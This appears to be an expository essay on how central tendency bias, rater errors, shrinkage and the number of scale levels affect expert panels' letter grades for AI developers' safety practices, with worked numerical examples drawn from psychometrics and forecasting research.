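# Central tendency bias and scale granularity in expert ratings of AI governance

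## Rating scales, rater errors and the scoring of AI developers

Central tendency bias is a rater's use of the middle levels of a scale more often than the cases warrant. Granularity is the number of levels on a scale and the spacing between them. Both matter when people grade something that has no natural unit, such as how well a company that develops advanced AI has prepared for a dangerous model. Panels now grade these companies by reading their policies, test reports and research, and sometimes their answers to a questionnaire, and then giving a single grade, such as a B or a 3 out of 5.

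Readers then use the mark to compare companies, which is usually why it was published. The Future of Life Institute publishes its *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts give letter grades, to make company practices "visible and comparable", and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) ranked the leaders by averages given to two decimal places. Whether the marks support such comparisons depends partly on how raters scored companies when the documents gave too little information, which happens often. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) marked 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators. They gave a 0 both where the evidence fell short and where their search found nothing, so a company that protects its models well without disclosing it gets the same 0 as one that leaves them unprotected.

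In AI governance, researchers ask AI experts to rate proposed safety measures and possible harms, and panels give whole companies letter grades. Other groups score each criterion on a list separately, as the nonprofit SaferAI does for safety frameworks (companies' published policies for keeping catastrophic risks from their models acceptable) and the Foundation Model Transparency Index does for openness. But most research on how people use rating scales comes from personnel offices, examination boards and opinion polls.

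### A panel of three raters

A scale is ordinal when its levels have an order but the distances between them may vary. A 4 is better than a 3 and a 3 is better than a 2, but the two steps need not be equally large. The midpoint is the middle level of a scale with an odd number of levels, such as the 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. A scale with six grades has no midpoint. DeCastellarnau (2017), in *A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality*, distinguishes scales that run from negative to positive, where the midpoint is neutral, from scales that run from nothing to a maximum, where it is not. Most marks for company safety use the second kind of scale, so a 3 out of 5 means that the company is moderately good.

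An anchor is a written description of what a level on a rating scale means. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines one for each of its six grades. A framework earns a C if it satisfies the core of a criterion but leaves notable areas for improvement, and a D if it satisfies the criterion only in part and leaves major ones. Two honest raters could easily disagree about whether an area for improvement is "notable" or "major", and Alaga and colleagues concede that raters may struggle to tell the six grades apart.

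The table below uses invented marks to illustrate the remaining terms. Three raters mark four companies from 1 to 5 on two criteria. The first figure in each cell is the mark for testing models for dangerous capabilities, and the second is the mark for protecting whistleblowers. The "warranted" column shows the marks an all-knowing judge would give, which a real panel would not have.

| Company | Warranted | Okafor | Lind | Reyes |
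|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 5 / 2 | 4 / 3 | 4 / 1 | 5 / 4 |
| Birch | 4 / 4 | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 | 4 / 4 |
| Cedar | 3 / 5 | 3 / 4 | 2 / 4 | 3 / 3 |
| Elm | 2 / 3 | 3 / 3 | 1 / 2 | 2 / 2 |

Discrimination is how well a set of ratings separates better cases from worse ones. On testing, Lind gives the four companies four different ratings, in the right order. Okafor separates Ash from the other three but gives those three the same rating.

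Agreement is how often, or how nearly, raters give the same case the same level. Three raters scoring four companies give twelve pairs of marks to compare on each criterion, and on the testing criterion, only three match. Agreement is easy to compute but also easy to overinterpret, because it depends on how many levels the raters had. The two scorers in the study by Wang and colleagues had only two levels to choose from, and they matched on 363 of 480 marks, or 75.6 percent. A little over half of the final marks were 1s, and two people marking at random at that rate would match about half the time.

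Reliability is the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between cases and not from error. A common estimate is the intraclass correlation, which Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980), in *Rating the Ratings*, give in two versions:

- for a single rater: (C − E) / (C + (k − 1)E)
- for the average of k raters: (C − E) / C

Here C and E are mean squares from an analysis of variance. C measures how widely the companies' average marks spread, and E measures the scatter left after allowing for each company's and each rater's average. For the testing marks, C is 2.97 and E is 0.31, so the reliability is 0.74 for one rater and 0.90 for the average of all three. That is high for a panel whose members mostly disagree. The formula leaves out the gap between Lind and Reyes, who never give the same testing mark but always put the companies in the same order.

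On whistleblowing, three of the twelve pairs again match, but the reliability of the average is just over 0.2 because the raters no longer agree on the ranking. Reporting only the rate of exact agreement would make the two criteria look equally trustworthy.

A separate question is whether the marks are valid, meaning that they measure what readers take them to measure. Ash has the highest average across both criteria and all three raters (3.50), followed by Birch (3.33), Cedar (3.17) and Elm (2.17). The warranted averages are 4.0 for Birch and Cedar, 3.5 for Ash and 2.5 for Elm, so a reader who used the published list to pick the best company would wrongly choose Ash. Higher agreement would not settle the question, since raters can share a mistake. Eckes (2017), in *Rater effects*, notes that high consensus and high consistency can both occur with low accuracy.

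### The classic rater errors

Severity is a rater's habit of marking lower than other raters across all cases, and leniency is the opposite. Lind is severe, and each of Lind's eight marks is one level below what the company deserves. This doesn't affect the ranking as long as Lind marks every company. If Lind marked only Ash and Birch, their scores would drop relative to the others' only because Lind had marked them.

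Okafor has central tendency bias. Six of Okafor's eight marks are 3s, compared with two in the warranted column. As a result, the marks distinguish less well between companies. A shift like Lind's cannot fix this, because adding or subtracting a level leaves tied companies tied.

People often confuse central tendency with restricted range, which is the bunching of marks around any one point of the scale. Saal and colleagues therefore recommend keeping "central tendency" for bunching around the midpoint, which makes it one kind of restricted range. If Okafor had marked everything one level higher, six of the eight marks would be 4s. The marks would be just as bunched, but no longer around the midpoint, so they would show restricted range without central tendency.

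Reyes shows the halo effect, in which a general impression of a case pulls a rater's marks on separate criteria together. Reyes marks testing perfectly but lets the impression from it influence the whistleblowing marks, so Ash gets a 4 for whistleblowing when it deserves a 2. The correlation between the two criteria is −0.4 in the warranted column but +0.94 in Reyes's marks. Halo has a strong form, in which the impression overrides evidence the rater has, and a weaker form, in which it fills in where the evidence is ambiguous. Panels that score AI companies from patchy public documents could easily show the weaker form.

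These terms come from early personnel research, much of it on soldiers. Thorndike (1920) examined officers' ratings of their men and found the correlations between different qualities "too high and too even". An early textbook, *Procedures in employment psychology*, repeats some of Thorndike's figures. When one judge rated 137 aviation cadets, the marks for intelligence correlated .51 with physique, .58 with leadership and .64 with character. Intelligence and physique are unlikely to be that closely related.

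The other names for rater errors soon followed, according to Saal and colleagues' history. In 1922 Kingsbury listed halo, "high-low raters" and a "fear of making distinctions", a precursor of central tendency. Kneeland added "lenient" in 1929 and Ford added "severe" in 1931. Guilford made the most systematic attempt to define and measure the errors in his 1954 textbook. Rugg had already concluded in 1922 that the remedy for one person's inadequate judgement was to average the judgements of several people.

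Averaging raters' marks helps. Examination boards often have two people mark the same work, and *Rater Effects and Double Scoring in IRT Proficiency Estimation* (Song, LeBeau and Lee, 2021) found in simulations that a second rating recovered some of the accuracy lost to rater effects. But averaging cancels errors only when some raters mark too high and others too low. If all three raters in the table marked like Okafor, their average would vary as little as Okafor's own marks.

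Sixty years after Thorndike, Saal and colleagues reviewed more than 20 articles from three journals and found that researchers used the same term for different statistics. The choice of statistic could reverse a result. In one of their own studies, police sergeants rated their subordinates on two kinds of form. The first form produced less halo when measured by the correlations between criteria, but the second produced less when measured by the spread of each officer's marks across criteria.

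Many researchers treated any gap between the average rating and the scale's midpoint as a sign of leniency or severity. This method is unreliable because it assumes that the average employee performs at the midpoint, when employers select and train people to do better than that. The typical AI developer likewise need not merit a C, so an average grade near C does not prove central tendency bias, nor does an average near D prove severity.

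Some researchers now avoid the word "error". Margaret Wu, writing in the journal issue that Eckes introduced, prefers "rater effects", because experts also disagree with each other and a rater whose scores differ greatly from the others' may be the best of them. Her point is especially relevant to AI governance, where nobody knows the correct scores.

A statistical pattern associated with rater error doesn't prove that the ratings are wrong. In *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, Pulakos (1983) randomly assigned 108 people to different kinds of training before they rated videotaped performances. Training people to avoid rating errors reduced halo but left accuracy unchanged, while training aimed at accuracy improved it. The example in the table may explain why error training didn't improve accuracy. Birch deserves a 4 on both criteria, but a rater who has learnt to distrust matching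 marks may give it two different ones.

### Four sources of a middling score

Suppose a panel publishes a C for a company. The score may be right because the company is middling. For example, it might test its models, but not for everything, and have only a vague whistleblowing policy. Careful raters would then give it Cs.

Raters may avoid the ends of the scale. Even when a company deserves an A or an F, a B, C or D exposes the rater to less argument. Wu describes this as a possible "play-safe" strategy that keeps raters' marks from standing out among their colleagues'.

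Raters may also use the midpoint to mean "cannot tell". In *Middle Alternatives Revisited*, Sturgis, Roberts and Smith found survey respondents doing this. In 2008, interviewers in Britain asked each of 3,113 people one of three questions, about the European Commission's performance, nanotechnology or genetically modified food. Interviewers then asked those who chose the "neither/nor" answer whether they held an opinion right in the middle or had no real opinion. The vast majority said they had no real opinion. Such answers disrupt the order of the scale, since a 3 that means "no idea" does not lie between a 2 and a 4.

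It is uncertain how far this applies to expert panels. The three topics were obscure to most of the public, and a person with no opinion can truthfully say "neither agree nor disagree", whereas giving a company a C makes a claim about it. Sturgis and colleagues expected fewer hidden "don't knows" where the middle answer names a definite position. But they also predicted that, among people with no opinion, those most interested in a subject would be the most likely to hide their lack of one, because they feel they ought to have an opinion, and invited experts probably feel this more than most people.

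Finally, the C may come from averaging. On the usual US conversion, an A counts as 4 and an F as 0, so one A and one F average 2, which is a C, even though neither rater thinks the company is middling. The two raters may have weighed different evidence, or one may be much more severe than the other. Averaging also treats the steps between grades as equal, which they may not be on an ordinal scale.

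A company can receive a published C because it is middling, because raters avoid the ends of the scale, because they use the middle for "cannot tell", or because an A and an F were averaged. Only the second and third are rater effects as the term is used here, meaning habits that put marks in the middle when the case does not belong there. Readers can spot an averaged A and F if they see the individual marks, which is a good reason to follow Alaga and colleagues' suggestion that a survey of graders document the variance and the raters' reasons as well as the average. But they cannot distinguish a middling company from cautious or baffled raters by individual marks alone, because each produces the same row of Cs. To do that, the organiser has to see how the same raters mark a company that plainly belongs at one end, and has to offer "cannot tell" as a separate answer, off the scale.

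## Theory: why a careful rater may choose the middle

A rater who cares only about accuracy will often give a mark closer to the middle than the evidence seems to call for. Documents can mislead, and an outstanding impression is more likely than an ordinary one to be partly due to luck, so it makes sense to discount it. Ratings may also cluster for less flattering reasons, because raters are saving effort, avoiding strong words, grading companies against each other or protecting themselves. A remedy for one of these may do nothing about another, so it helps to ask what each explanation predicts that the others do not.

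### Shrinkage towards the expected average

Early experimenters on the sense of time noticed that people overestimate the short intervals in a series and underestimate the long ones. Others found the same pull towards the middle in judgements of weight, force and length. *Experimental Studies in Judgment* (Hollingworth, 1913) reprints a 1910 paper in which ten students looked at a cardboard square for five seconds, waited five seconds and then picked its match from 30 squares on a wall. The squares came in sets of five, and the sets moved gradually up the range of sizes. The students overestimated an 11 cm square by 0.31 cm when it was the largest in its set and by 1.31 cm when it was the smallest. They overestimated squares in general, so the effect of the set shows in the 1 cm difference between the two figures.

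In 2000 Huttenlocher, Hedges and Vevea explained such results as sound statistics. People remember a length or a shade imperfectly, and they combine the faulty memory with what they know about the whole set. The same reasoning applies to grading companies. Before reading anything, a rater has some idea of how good companies usually are (the prior mean) and how much they vary (the prior variance). Reading the documents gives the rater a signal, which is the company's true merit plus a random error. The variance of that error is the noise variance. Shrinkage means moving the signal part of the way back to the prior mean:

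rating = prior mean + w × (signal − prior mean)

The best w balances two kinds of error. A large w lets in more of the noise, which adds w² × noise variance to the expected squared error. A small w ignores real differences between companies, which adds (1 − w)² × prior variance. The sum is smallest when

w = prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance)

If merit and error both have a standard deviation of 1 on a scale from 0 to 4 with a prior mean of 2, then w is 1/2, and a rater whose evidence points to a 4 should give a 3. Reporting the evidence at face value would produce an average squared error of 1, and so would ignoring the documents and giving every company a 2. Giving the mark halfway between the evidence and the prior mean cuts the error to 0.5. The marks then have half the variance of the companies' merit, although the rater has made no mistake.

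If this is why marks cluster, they should cluster around the average the rater expected, which need not be the midpoint. A rater who expects AI companies to merit a 1, and who weights that expectation and the evidence equally, would turn evidence of a 4 into a 2.5 and evidence of a 2 into a 1.5. The pull toward the expected average should also be stronger when the evidence is thinner, and this can change a ranking. Suppose the rater expects a 2. One company publishes a great deal, so the noise variance is only 0.25, and its documents point to a 3. Another publishes little, so the noise variance is 3, and its documents point to a 4. With w at 0.8 and 0.25, the marks are 2.8 and 2.5, so the company whose documents point to the higher mark ranks second.

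The same arithmetic helps bad companies that disclose little. If a company's few documents point to a 0, it gets a 1.5, but it would get a 0.4 if it fully disclosed the same failings. Raters can avoid rewarding nondisclosure by treating it as evidence of poor performance, which lowers the signal itself. Wang and colleagues did this by giving a 0 wherever their search found nothing.

Xiang, Graeber and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence and central tendency in perceptual judgment*, tested whether noise drives the effect. They showed 300 people arrays of 15 to 65 dots, for a tenth of a second or two seconds, and asked how many dots there were and how confident they felt. Before each block of trials, they told people the average number of dots. Estimates were biased more strongly toward that average after the brief exposures, and also when people felt less confident.

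Counting dots is very different from judging a safety framework, but economists find a similar pattern in more deliberate choices. Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, studied risky choices, beliefs and economic forecasts, and found that people who were unsure of the right answer tended towards an intermediate one. A later working paper by Enke, Graeber, Oprea and Yang, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Behavioral attenuation* (2024), reports that greater uncertainty went with weaker responses to the facts in 93% of its experiments. In problems with a correct solution, people always responded less strongly than the solution required. These results are consistent with shrinkage, but they don't show whether people shrink by the right amount. *Past visual experiences weigh in on body size estimation* applies the same weighting to answers on a scale from 1 to 7, which is closer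 to what a grader does.

The evidence behind the 2000 account is in dispute. *On the Category Adjustment Model* re-examines that study and reports apparent defects, including division by zero. It finds no evidence that participants learned the distribution of sizes and used it in their judgements. Researchers also disagree about whether people lean towards the average of everything they have seen or only towards the last few items. If only the last few matter, a company's grade depends partly on which company the rater marked just before it.

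Researchers also disagree about how memory affects the pull toward the middle. Hollingworth thought the pull was a perceptual effect that faded as the task became a memory test. *Category Effects on Estimates of Stimuli* reports that, for line lengths, the pull appeared only when people judged from memory, not while the line was in view. If the same is true of documents, raters who keep the policies open while grading should pull their grades toward the middle less than raters who work from memory.

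### Why averaging cautious marks goes wrong

Shrinkage helps a single rater, but it can leave a panel's average too close to the middle. Suppose seven raters with independent errors grade a company that merits a 4. On average, each sees evidence of a 4 and gives a 3, so the expected panel average is also 3. Averaging the seven raw signals before shrinking the result would be more accurate. Averaging divides the noise variance by seven, so w becomes 1 / (1 + 1/7), or 7/8, and the expected mark is 2 + 7/8 × 2 = 3.75.

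Across all companies, the mean squared error is about 0.29 for the average of cautious marks and 0.125 for the pooled signals. Even a plain average of the raw signals, with no shrinkage, would have an error of only 0.14. The cautious marks do worse because each rater shrinks their mark toward the middle to allow for their own error, and averaging keeps all of that shrinkage even though it cancels most of the errors.

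Forecasters have the same problem, and many of them correct for it by "extremising", which means moving an average forecast closer to 0 or 1. In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) replaced an average probability p with pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ). When a is 2.5, a forecast of 0.6 becomes about 0.73. They reason that a forecaster who says 0.6 is allowing for information that others may have. If everyone says 0.6 for different reasons, somebody who knew all the reasons could be much more confident. They point out that each forecaster may be perfectly well calibrated, and they don't regard the individual caution as a bias.

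They tried the correction on 80 two-outcome questions from a forecasting tournament. The best value of a was 2.43 for people who rated themselves as more expert on a question and 3.08 for the others. Experts presumably think they are missing less information, so they hedge less. The correction cut the experts' Brier score, a measure of squared error, from 0.187 to 0.148, and the non-experts' from 0.196 to 0.139.

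Baron and colleagues also identify a reason that averages can fall too close to the middle even when raters aren't being cautious. Near the end of a scale, errors have room to go in only one direction. If the seven raters reported their raw signals for the company that merits a 4, about half the signals would be above 4 and the raters would have to record them as 4, so the expected average would be about 3.6. Taking the median avoids this problem but doesn't undo deliberate hedging.

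Grades are more like quantities than probabilities, so the closest parallel is *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015). Satopää and Ungar proved that if forecasters are individually reliable but differ, any weighted average of their forecasts varies too little around the prior mean. They also showed that the correction, called extremising, has to move the average away from the prior mean, not towards the nearest end of the scale. If it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast is 30%, the corrected forecast should be higher than 30%, even though 30% is nearer to 0% than to 100%. Likewise, if the typical AI company merits a D and a panel gives one company an average of C−, extremising would raise that company's grade.

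All this assumes that the raters' errors are independent. If all seven raters read the same dossier and it misleads them in the same way, averaging doesn't reduce the error, w stays at 1/2, and the right answer is still 3. If half of the error variance is common to all seven, the right answer is about 3.27. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) reaches the same conclusion for probabilities. Averaging two forecasts counts the prior twice, which is the reason for extremising, but shared information weakens that reason and can even justify pulling the average inwards.

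Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, looked for a correction that would be safe without knowing how much the experts' evidence overlaps. They assumed, roughly, that each extra expert adds less than the one before. For seven experts, plain averaging then guarantees about 25% of the improvement over the prior mean that someone with all the information could achieve, and extremising the average by a fixed factor raises the guarantee to about 31%. They also proved a limit on this gain, because the best factor is large when the experts' evidence is independent, while no correction is best when it is identical.

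A fixed correction is a poor fit for a panel rating AI companies, because the panel's members mostly read the same public documents and the organiser can't tell from the marks how much of their error is shared. The forum post *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* also notes that the extremising factor is an extra number that somebody has to choose. The organiser can't tune it on past results, as forecasters can with elections and wars, because nobody ever finds out what grade a company deserved.

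It seems better to collect raters' grades before they hedge them. Baron and colleagues suggest asking forecasters how likely they would be to be right if they had all the available information, though they expect the answers to be noisier. A panel's organiser could similarly ask raters what grade the documents point to and, separately, how far they trust the documents. The organiser could then average the grades and shrink only the average.

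### Satisficing and the hidden "don't know"

Some raters who choose the middle haven't weighed the evidence at all. Herbert Simon coined the word "satisficing" for settling on an option that is good enough, and in 1991 the survey researcher Jon Krosnick applied it to people answering questionnaires. Krosnick argued that people satisfice more often when a question is difficult and when they are less able or less motivated to answer it. The midpoint is a convenient choice for them because it is easy to find and hard to criticise.

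A satisficer could form a view but doesn't make the effort. A rater who uses the midpoint to mean "cannot tell", like most of the respondents whom Sturgis and colleagues questioned further, may have tried hard and failed. On the scale from 0 to 4, a rater who shrinks their ratings toward the middle gives a 3 for strong evidence and something higher for stronger evidence, whereas the other two give a 2 in both cases.

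Shrinkage should be easiest to distinguish from satisficing and hidden "don't knows" when raters expect most companies to be bad. If they think the typical company merits a 1, shrinkage produces a cluster of marks around 1, while satisficing and hidden "don't knows" still produce a spike at exactly 2. Satisficing should also increase towards the end of a long list of criteria, as raters tire. If there is a separate "cannot tell" box, raters who don't know should tick it instead of choosing 2. Satisficing raters may tick it too, so the number of ticks would not reliably measure missing evidence.

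Hernández, Espejo and González-Romá (2006), in *The Functioning of Central Categories Middle Level and Sometimes*, list further reasons for picking the middle answer, including indifference, failure to understand the statement and reluctance to reveal a feeling. They also describe a way to detect the problem, which is to check whether each answer in turn becomes the most likely one as the true level rises. Earlier studies had found that when the middle answer had a label such as "Not sure", even people in the middle were often more likely to choose a neighbouring answer. Among 932 Spanish health workers, the labels "Middle level" and "Sometimes" passed this check on six of seven questions. A C that means "moderately good" is closer to those labels than to "Not sure", which is mildly reassuring, although Hernández and colleagues warn that a clear label doesn't guarantee that people use the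 answer as intended.

### Strongly worded ends

A rater with good evidence and a firm opinion may still stop one level short of the end of the scale. Berk (2010), in *The Secret to The "Best" Ratings from Any Evaluation Scale*, calls this end-aversion and attributes it to end levels that sound too strong. It is most likely with absolutes such as "always" and "never", or with verdicts such as "excellent" and "poor". Berk suggests softening the ends to "almost always" and "almost never", or adding levels, expecting that raters will rarely use the outermost ones.

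End-aversion affects only ratings at the ends of the scale. A rater who avoids 0 and 4 gives 1 and 3 instead, but still gives a 1, 2 or 3 to every company that merits one. Shrinkage also changes the rating of a company that merits a 3. More evidence should reduce shrinkage but not end-aversion, which should weaken when the label is reworded. In AI governance, the top label can be a very strong claim. An A for a safety framework may sound like a promise that nothing terrible will happen, and a careful expert could refuse to make that promise about any company, even the best one imaginable. If the anchors described only what a company has done, the rater could give an A without vouching for the result.

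AI models that grade show a similar pattern. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) reports that GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, scored poor drawings from a clinical test too high and good ones too low, although it was usually within one level of the correct score. Image models trained specifically on the task did not show the same pattern at the ends of the scale. The paper's hypothesis is that GPT-5 learned to avoid extreme ratings from the human preferences used in its training. That is plausible, but a model that was unsure about the drawings would also have good reason to stay near the middle. Using milder labels for the ends of the scale would help to distinguish these explanations, because it should reduce an aversion to strong words but not uncertainty about the drawings.

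### Marks that depend on the other companies

Raters may judge a company by its place among the other companies they have in mind, rather than against a fixed standard. The psychologist Allen Parducci proposed in the 1960s that people make judgements this way. In his range-frequency theory, the judgement of a case is a weighted average of two values, often with roughly equal weights. The range value is the case's position between the worst case (0) and the best (1). The frequency value is the share of the other cases that it beats.

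The table below applies equal weights to invented companies and converts the result to a scale from 0 to 4. One panel grades only the four companies shown, and the other also grades a fifth company whose merit is 10.

| Company's merit | Mark among four | Mark with the fifth company added |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 2.67 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 4 | 2.25 |

The company with a merit of 5 drops from top marks to just above the middle without changing anything it does. A reader comparing the two panels' reports would conclude that its safety practices had got much worse.

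The theory predicts clustering if we add the assumption that raters have more extreme cases in mind than the ones in front of them. Without that assumption, the worst case present gets the lowest mark, the best gets the highest, and the frequency value spreads out the rest. An expert who compares AI developers with an ideal company and a wholly reckless one will put all the real ones somewhere in between. Another expert who agrees completely about the facts, but thinks only of the companies on the list, will use the whole scale.

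Parducci's range-frequency theory and shrinkage make opposite predictions about adding an excellent company to the list. Range-frequency theory predicts that the other companies' marks will fall, as in the table. Shrinkage predicts that they will rise, especially where there is little evidence, because the newcomer raises the average that raters expect. Judgements of Hollingworth's 11 cm square shifted as shrinkage predicts. But Hollingworth's students were judging actual size by finding a matching square, while range-frequency theory is about the use of words such as "large" and "small". A letter grade is closer to those words, particularly when its anchor is vague. An organiser could test the two predictions with little effort by adding an invented company with an outstanding record to half of the raters' lists.

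### What raters stand to gain or lose

The remaining explanation is that choosing the middle benefits the rater. It saves reading time, avoids the enemies that low marks make, and avoids the embarrassment that an unusual mark may cause. These motives don't all work in the same way.

The effort of gathering information affects marks through shrinkage. A rater on a flat fee has little reason to read the last hundred pages, and a rater who reads less has a noisier signal. If the noise variance rises from 1 to 3, w falls to 1/4, and the rater gives a 2.5 instead of a 3 when the evidence points to a 4. That mark is still reasonable given how little the rater has read. Paying for more hours, or giving each rater fewer companies, should spread the marks out.

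Fear of conflict pushes marks to the middle only when high and low marks are both risky. If only the rated companies complain, raters are safer marking high, which produces leniency. Most of the motives Berk lists, such as friendship and the hope of a favour in return, also raise marks, and Berk adds that raters who feel incompetent tend to mark high too. With AI companies, both extremes may well be risky, since an expert may have to answer to critics of the industry for an A and to the company for an F.

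A wish to match colleagues does lead raters to the middle, and can do so even if none of them dislikes strong marks. Suppose each rater cares equally about being close to the truth and being close to the other raters' average, and gives a mark that lies a fraction c of the way from the prior mean to their own signal. With w at 1/2, a rater expects both the truth and a colleague's signal to lie halfway between the prior mean and their own signal. They expect the colleague's mark to lie only a fraction c of the way from the prior mean to that halfway point. The best fraction is then c = 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × c × 1/2, which gives c = 1/3. Evidence pointing to a 4 produces a mark of about 2.67, compared with 3 for raters who care only about the truth. Raters give the prior mean more weight than it deserves because they all share it, which makes it the easiest point to agree on.

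Secret ratings could help separate these causes. If raters submit their marks before any discussion and nobody can trace a mark to its author, fear of conflict and the wish to match other raters should weaken, while shrinkage, end-aversion and the effect of the other companies on the list should remain. But anonymous raters also have less reason to read the documents carefully, so they may still choose the middle out of ignorance.

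## Theory: what more levels add and when they stop helping

A rater who thinks a company merits a 2.4 but must choose a whole grade gives it a 2. The missing 0.4 is an example of rounding loss, the information lost when a judgement is finer than the scale allows. This loss shrinks quickly as levels are added, and once a scale has five to seven levels, it is usually small compared with the rater's own errors.

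### Rounding loss without rater error

Engineers face the same problem when they digitize a continuous signal. Max (1960), in *Quantizing for Minimum Distortion*, worked out where to cut a normally distributed quantity so that a fixed number of levels loses as little as possible. With two levels, the best cut is at the average, and the best guess for any case above the cut is 0.80 standard deviations above the average. The mean squared error of such guesses is 36% of the original variance, so the two levels keep 64% of it.

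The table gives the share of variance kept as the number of levels increases. The last column is for a quality spread evenly between its lowest and highest values, where N levels lose 1/N² of the variance.

| Levels | Kept, normal quality | Gain over the row above | Kept, evenly spread quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | | 75% |
| 3 | 81% | 17 points | 89% |
| 4 | 88% | 7 points | 94% |
| 5 | 92% | 4 points | 96% |
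| 6 | 94% | 2 points | 97% |
| 7 | 96% | 1 point | 98% |
| 13 | 99% | 3 points | 99% |

A letter scale from F to A+ with every plus and minus has 13 levels, but going from seven levels to 13 adds less than going from three to four.

These figures assume well-placed cuts. Cox (1957) had earlier treated the question of where to place them as one of condensing observations into a few groups. On Max's best five-level scale, the middle level takes about 30% of cases, its neighbours 24% each and the end levels 11% each, so a good scale used perfectly still produces more middling marks than extreme ones. Five evenly spaced levels keep up to 91.8% of the variance if the spacing suits the cases, almost as much as the 92.0% kept with ideal cuts.

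Levels spaced poorly for the cases being rated lose much more information. Suppose AI companies differ little, with merits centred on a C and a standard deviation of half a grade. On a scale of whole grades, 68% of them get a C, hardly any get an A or an F, and the grades keep only about 75% of the variance in merit. Three well-placed levels would keep 81%. An organiser who wants to separate such companies should put more levels around C, since adding levels only at the ends of the scale won't help.

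The same arithmetic gives the variance lost to end-aversion. If merit has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on a scale from 0 to 4, whole grades keep 91% of the variance, but a rater who never gives a 0 or a 4 keeps 80%. With seven levels over the same range, a rater who avoids both ends keeps 91%, which supports Berk's advice to add outer levels.

Rounding also weakens the measured correlation between a grade and anything else. *Scale Coarseness as a Methodological Artifact* (Aguinis, Pierce and Culpepper, 2009) recommends correction factors from a 1940 textbook: 0.816 for two levels, 0.943 for five and 0.970 for seven. A true correlation of .50 between two qualities, each marked on five levels, shows up as .50 × 0.943 × 0.943, or .44. Anyone who checks whether safety grades predict company conduct will find a weaker relationship than the real one, even if the graders made no mistakes.

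### Seven graders who make mistakes

Real graders make mistakes. If a panel of seven marks companies from 0 to 4, and each grader's error has a standard deviation of 0.7, the error variance of one judgement is 0.49. Rounding adds to this variance. If judgements can fall anywhere between two grades, the rounding errors spread evenly over one step, and their variance is width²/12, where the width is the distance between grades. That comes to 0.083 for whole grades and 0.0075 for grades with pluses and minuses, which lie about 0.3 apart.

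Averaging seven marks divides the variance by seven, and taking the difference between two companies doubles it. If two companies are equally good and all the errors are independent, their panel means will differ by more than

1.96 × √(2 × variance / 7)

only one time in twenty. Without any rounding, that gap is 0.73. It is 0.74 with pluses and minuses and 0.79 with whole grades. On all three scales, then, averages of 2.1 and 2.7 are compatible with equal merit. Adding an eighth grader who also uses whole grades brings the gap down to 0.74, so one more person is worth about as much as eight or so more levels.

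The multiplier of 1.96 applies when the graders' error is known. An organiser who has to estimate it from the 14 marks should use 2.18, which raises the unrounded gap to 0.82. Rankings need even more caution, because eight companies make 28 pairs, and if all eight were equally good, one or two pairs would be expected to pass the test by chance.

The gap is smaller if the same seven people mark both companies, because differences in severity then cancel out. Suppose 0.24 of the 0.49 comes from stable differences in severity. Only the other 0.25 affects the comparison, and the gap falls from 0.73 to 0.52. Rounding now matters relatively more, and raises the gap to 0.60 with whole grades and 0.53 with pluses and minuses.

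Errors that all seven graders share have the opposite effect. If each company's public documents mislead the whole panel by an amount with a standard deviation of 0.3, the gap goes from 0.52 back up to 0.98, nearly a full grade. Neither a finer scale nor more graders would reduce this shared error.

Finer grades help cautious raters more. When merit has a standard deviation of 1 and error one of 0.7, the best amount of shrinkage moves each judgement about a third of the way towards the expected average. A whole-grade step then covers about 1.5 grades of merit, and the rounding variance, measured in merit, rises from 0.083 to 0.185. The companies' merits must be about 0.86 apart with whole grades, or 0.75 apart with pluses and minuses, for the panel means to differ by enough. A finer scale preserves the small differences that remain after shrinkage, though it can't undo the shrinkage itself.

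All of this assumes that raters judge as well on a finer scale as on a coarser one. They may not, because it is hard to write 13 clearly different anchors, and raters may choose between a B and a B+ arbitrarily. The panel would gain nothing from switching from whole grades to pluses and minuses if the switch raised the graders' error even slightly, from 0.70 to a little over 0.75. Only experiments with human raters can show whether that happens.

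### Why some disagreement helps an average

Aguinis and colleagues argue that averaging more answers doesn't remove rounding loss. A person whose true opinion is 4.4 circles a 4 on every question, so each answer is too low by the same 0.4. They simulated questionnaires with 2, 7 or 15 questions and 2 to 20 levels, and found that the number of questions made practically no difference to the loss.

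Their simulation had no measurement error, however, so the answers to different questions were exact copies of one another. When raters err independently, their average can recover a fraction that no single mark could express. If a company merits a 2.4 and raters' errors have a standard deviation of only 0.1, most raters give a 2, and the expected panel mean is 2.16. With a standard deviation of 0.7, some give a 1 or a 3, and the expected mean is 2.40.

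Precise raters therefore need a fine scale more than noisy ones do. A panel that discusses each company until its members agree also needs one, because they will all round the same way. With a large panel of experts who rate independently, five levels are enough for the average to distinguish companies that fall between grades, though never to the hundredth of a point.

### The case for seven levels

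In the early 1950s psychologists began to treat a person making judgements as a communication channel. They measured information in bits, where one bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely alternatives, two bits among four, and three bits among eight. They increased the number of different stimuli and calculated how much of the information in them the person's answers conveyed. The amount at which this levels off is the channel capacity.

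Miller (1956) collected the results in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*. Irwin Pollack had asked listeners to identify tones by number and told them the right answer each time. They never confused two or three tones and rarely confused four, but often made mistakes with five or more. Their capacity levelled off at about 2.5 bits, equivalent to telling six tones apart perfectly. Wendell Garner found 2.3 bits for loudness, or about five levels. The figure was 1.9 bits for the saltiness of water and up to 3.9 for the position of a pointer on a line. Across all the qualities, the mean was 2.6 bits, or 6.5 levels, with a range of 3 to 15 levels.

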